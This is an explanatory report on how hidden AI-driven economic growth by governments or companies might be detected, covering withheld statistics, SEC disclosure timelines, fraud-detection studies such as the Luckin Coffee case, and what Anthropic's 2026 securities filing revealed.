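Withheld figures are weaker evidence of a hidden AI boom when the government often withholds figures for other reasons. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a state is hiding a boom. If such a state would withhold the figures 80% of the time, and states not hiding a boom would do so only 10% of the time, withheld figures raise the probability to 7.5%. If states not hiding a boom would withhold them 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 1.3%.

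A government that withholds figures could be hiding a slump or a boom, and a slump is the more familiar reason. Some American officials nevertheless assume that secrecy conceals strength. Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, said he assumed the best Chinese AI was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). Someone who always assumes this learns nothing new when a particular figure disappears.

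A careful government might prefer to keep publishing statistics and alter only a few numbers. That avoids the alarm that stopping publication would cause, but the false figures must stay consistent with fuel deliveries, foreign trade records and one another for as long as the growth continues.

### From an anomaly to an accepted explanation

The detection times above apply only to noticing that something is unusual. Attributing it to AI takes more evidence. Extra electricity might go to an aluminium smelter, and extra steel to warships. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10-megawatt load could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

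Finding a data centre does not show what its computers are used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because companies rent computers from one another under agreements that are sometimes secret. If this is true of commercial sites in the United States, a foreign military site would be even harder to assess. Analysts might have to infer its purpose from the engineers hired to work there or from products that appear later.

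Convincing other governments can take longer than either step. An intelligence agency may be sure of its conclusion but unable to show its sources. Commercial satellite images are easier to share, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on permits and company statements. The images show that a building exists, but a government that doubts its ally's explanation can still argue that it is an ordinary data centre.

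Past cases suggest delays of years. Specialists described Pyongyang's brighter nights three years before the international press took much notice. The IMF censured Argentina more than five years after Cavallo's first online price data. A possible military threat would get a faster response than a false inflation rate, but an economy that doubled every year would grow 40-fold in the time the IMF took.

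## Could a company's AI-driven growth go unnoticed?

A company's growth can go unnoticed by the public, but the company can't hide its finances from everyone. Auditors, tax officials and lenders examine its accounts, and its sales appear in customers' books. Most of these people must keep what they see confidential, though, and night-light and customs data don't track companies individually. Published trade figures don't name importers, and a software firm in a rented office hardly changes the light of its city.

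### What companies must publish

In the United States, any company with shares on an exchange must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, which publishes the reports. An unlisted company must also report if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders, or at least 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or professional investors), according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*. Because the test doesn't depend on sales, a company with $50 billion of sales and 1,000 accredited shareholders could keep its accounts private.

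Larger listed companies have 40 days to report after each of the first three quarters, and others have 45, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. The largest must file their audited annual report within 60 days of the end of the year, according to Knopman, a financial training firm. If a large company's sales jump on 1 January, the first report to include the increase is due by 10 May, while the first to include a jump on 1 October is due around 1 March.

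The wait may soon get longer, because in May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. A jump in sales on 1 July might then not appear in official reports for eight months. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, call the proposal potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harm.

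Private companies can wait much longer to disclose their finances. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, started in 2021. It gave the SEC a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the public got its first full view of the company's finances on 26 October. The SEC had held the figures for about four months before anyone outside could check them.

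### Revenue that grows faster than the business

Published accounts can be false. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, tested whether physical measures of a business could expose false revenue. They took companies that the SEC had charged with inflating revenue in an annual report and paired each with a competitor that had not been charged. They compared growth in revenue with growth in staff, shops or floor space, from the year before the fraud to its first year.

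The staff comparison covered 110 fraudulent companies and 110 others, according to the NC State press release *Failing The Sniff Test*. Revenue growth differed from staff growth by about 20 percentage points in the fraudulent companies and about 4 points in the rest. A smaller comparison, of 50 companies on each side, used industry-specific measures such as the number of shops or hospital visits. The gap still helped identify fraud after Brazel and colleagues allowed for other known warning signs.

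Most of these measures came from the same annual filings as the false revenue, so the check worked because the companies inflated their sales but not the other figures. A more careful fraudster would inflate the headcount too. The sample also contains only frauds that the SEC caught, and those may have had unusually large gaps between sales and the other measures.

For AI companies, a large gap between revenue growth and workforce growth may be weak evidence of fraud, because software can serve twice as many customers with few extra staff. If an AI company's revenue doubles while its workforce grows by 20%, the gap is 80 points, four times the average among the frauds, yet every figure may be true. Computing power is a better measure to compare with sales, but the company also uses it for research that brings in no revenue yet.

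### Counting cars from space

Some investors collect their own measures. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied satellite counts of cars outside the shops of 44 American retailers from 2011 to 2017. The data contained 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 shops. For each retailer and quarter, they divided the number of parked cars by the number of spaces, using only shops that satellites had also photographed a year earlier. Target's car parks, for example, were 26.37% full in the third quarter of 2016, down from 26.94%.

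When growth in this fill rate was one standard deviation higher (about 5%), growth in sales at existing shops was 0.8 percentage points higher. Average sales growth was only 1.3%, so the signal is useful, though noisy. The satellites photograph each car park at about the same time of day, between late morning and early afternoon, and miss underground parking. Falling car numbers were a much stronger signal than rising ones, which makes the method less useful for finding hidden growth.

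Katona and colleagues tested whether the car counts predicted results that retailers had yet to announce, and whether investors could profit from them. They did not look for fraud. Buying shares in the retailers with the strongest growth in car counts and betting against those with the weakest would have earned 4.76% over the three days around the announcements. Share prices had moved little beforehand. The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so a few funds could know how a retailer was doing while most investors did not. The same could happen with an AI company, because an investor who spots hidden growth makes more money by keeping quiet.

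### Luckin Coffee

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that listed in New York in May 2019, is the best example of outsiders estimating a company's sales by hand. On 31 January 2020 the American investment firm Muddy Waters published an anonymous 89-page report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), which accused the chain of inventing much of its revenue.

The investigators had sent 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff to film shops from opening to closing time. They discarded any day with more than ten minutes of video missing. This left 981 complete days at 620 of the chain's 4,507 shops, or 11,260 hours of video. The shops averaged 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 at weekends. Some closed for part of the weekend, so a typical shop opened for 1.79 weekend days:

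orders per day = (5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) ÷ 7 = 230.4

The investigators also collected 25,843 receipts and estimated from them that customers bought 1.14 items per order on average. That put sales at 263 items per shop per day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, and its forecast for the fourth quarter, when the filming took place, implied between 483 and 506. The receipts also showed that Luckin had overstated its average price by about 12%.

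Nearly half the attempts to film a full day failed, in some cases because staff asked the observers to leave. The sample also overrepresented older shops, as those that had opened by May 2019 made up 77% of the days filmed but only 59% of the chain. Older shops usually sell more, so this probably biased the estimate in Luckin's favor.

Readers had reason to be wary, because Muddy Waters makes money when share prices fall. *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* (Ding, 2020) reports that Luckin denied the allegations and that another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company. In early April, Luckin admitted that it had greatly overstated its sales. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020), the annual external audit discovered the misconduct. The video had made the fraud public first, but auditors could examine the transactions themselves.

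According to the SEC, Luckin used related companies to fabricate more than $300 million of sales from at least April 2019 to January 2020. Employees created a false operations database and altered bank records. Luckin raised more than $864 million from investors during the fraud, and agreed to a penalty without admitting or denying the charges. Because related companies can help fake sales, records from customers or suppliers are an independent check only if those businesses are really separate from the company.

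The SEC's figure allows a rough check of the outside estimate. Overstating the number of items sold by 69% and the price by 12% would put reported revenue about 90% above the true figure. The SEC alleged that Luckin had overstated revenue by about 45% for the period ending in September 2019. If that means 45% of reported revenue was false, the reported figure was 82% above the true one, and the investigators came close. If it means reported revenue was 45% above the true figure, their estimate of the exaggeration was twice as large as the SEC's. They had also compared sales reported for the summer with customers counted in the autumn and winter, so an exact match would have been partly luck.

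### Estimating an AI company's sales

An AI company has no coffee shops to film, but other businesses record parts of its activity:

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by chip makers and cloud companies | Spending on computing | Often the customer's name, and what the computers do |
| Power agreements | Planned size of a data centre | How much of it is in use, and by whom |
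| Card-payment panels | Subscriptions bought by individuals | Businesses that pay by invoice |
| Website visits and app downloads | Growth in the number of users | What the users pay |

Card-payment panels come closest to Luckin's receipts. A data firm collects the transactions of a sample of cardholders and scales them up. Suppose a panel covers 2% of cardholders and contains 60,000 subscriptions to an AI service at $20 a month. That implies 3 million subscribers paying $720 million a year. The panel measures subscriptions quite well, but outsiders have to guess what share of the company's revenue comes from individuals. If the share is 15%, total revenue is $4.8 billion, but if it is 10%, the total is $7.2 billion.

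Sales through other companies add to the uncertainty. If a business pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model and the provider keeps $20, the AI company may record revenue of $100 or $80, depending on its contract and the accounting rules. An outsider who measures every payment correctly can still estimate revenue $20 too high or too low.

### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Outsiders can test such methods against the official figures in Anthropic's October filing. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion for half a year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), so a full-year estimate would need to be about twice that even without further growth.

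Estimates of AI revenue are often "run rates", which multiply the latest month's sales by 12. Suppose a company's sales grew by 20% a month and came to $16.3 billion over six months, rising from $1.6 billion in the first month to $4.1 billion in the last. Its run rate at the end would be $49 billion, three times the revenue in its half-year accounts, and both figures would be correct. Readers therefore can't judge an estimate of Anthropic's run rate against the $16.3 billion without knowing how sales changed from month to month.

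Computing contracts would have been a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would take nearly 25 years to bring in that much revenue. The contracts reflect how much Anthropic expects to grow, while a supplier's current bills are closer to what the company is using now. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's revenue had overtaken its computing costs, so even with those bills, an analyst who assumed revenue would stay below those costs would have underestimated its sales.

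The profit figures alone could also have led someone to conclude that Anthropic was failing. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. He explains that most of the loss came from notes that could turn into shares. As its shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger liability for the notes, although no cash had left the company.

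### Growth that stays inside the company

Outside estimates of sales can't measure work that a company doesn't sell. An AI developer can keep its best model from customers and use it to write its own software, run experiments and design the next model. Card payments and app downloads would not reflect that work.

American accounting rules generally require companies to record research spending as a cost straight away, so a valuable discovery can first appear in the accounts as a loss. If an AI company moved 30% of its computers from serving customers to research, its sales might fall by 30% and its electricity use might stay the same, while its research sped up enormously. In nearly every record in the table, the company would appear to be stagnating or shrinking.

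Anthropic disclosed some of this internal work itself. In its securities filing, the company said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In a separate post that month, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

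None of the outside records described above could have produced these numbers. Suppliers might have noticed higher demand for computing, and recruiters might have noticed a change in hiring, but neither would know whether people or AI wrote the code. The figures also don't measure growth in output. Forty-five times as much code isn't 45 times as much useful software, since an engineer might accept repetitive AI-written code that is twice as long as what a person would have written. The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

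Anthropic also had a reason to publicise its progress because it was about to sell shares. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who believe in that plan would welcome evidence that it is working. A company that feared regulation or wanted to keep its methods from competitors might say much less.

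Going public requires a company to disclose more about its risks than about its research results. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the risks in Anthropic's filing range from its conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own. Parekh counted 94 pages of risks. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal business.

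### Sales between subsidiaries

A group of companies can also make its growth hard to follow by spreading income across countries. Suppose an American AI developer charges its Irish subsidiary $1 billion to use a model, and the subsidiary sells $5 billion of services to customers. The group has earned $5 billion from outsiders, but adding the two companies' revenues gives $6 billion, and the American company's own accounts show only $1 billion.

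A listed parent company must publish accounts for the whole group, which exclude sales between companies in the group. For a private group, outsiders may have only the accounts of a few subsidiaries in countries that require their publication, and these can be many months old. Tax authorities see more, but each mainly sees the part of the business in its own country. Income can also move between subsidiaries without any change in what the group produces, as happened in Ireland in 2015.

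### How long could it last?

A listed American company could probably keep a large rise in sales out of its reports for only four or five months, or about eight if half-yearly reporting goes ahead. Customers, suppliers and investors with paid data might notice sooner. To hide the rise for longer, the company would have to falsify its accounts and get them past an auditor. Luckin published false figures during 2019, but its annual audit uncovered the fraud. A company hiding real sales, unlike one inventing them, would also have to explain where the cash had come from.

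Growth in internal research could stay hidden for longer, perhaps a year or two. Investors would see higher spending on computing and ask what it was for, but the company could answer in general terms. Staff would know about the growth, and outsiders would eventually suspect it as the company's products improved.

A private company could keep its exact revenue secret for as long as it stayed below the shareholder thresholds. It would struggle to hide the broad trend for more than a few months if it had millions of customers. If it used its best models only internally, it might be able to hide the trend for several years, provided it could pay for the computing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and a company with that much would not need new investors for some time. Its existing investors might know about the growth, but confidentiality agreements could keep them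 quiet.

State protection would remove more of the checks. *The Big China Short* (The Wire China, April 2020) reported that China routinely refused foreign regulators access to audit papers, citing laws on state secrets. American inspectors have had access since 2022, but only to the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A Chinese AI laboratory with no foreign shareholders and a ministry as its only customer would have no reason to show them its accounts. The state could also order the laboratory's suppliers and tax office to stay silent.

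A company that operates as a closed laboratory could conceal its growth for several years, about as long as a government could conceal a secret research programme. Outsiders would have no sales to count, unlike the investigators who could stand in a Luckin shop and count cups of coffee.
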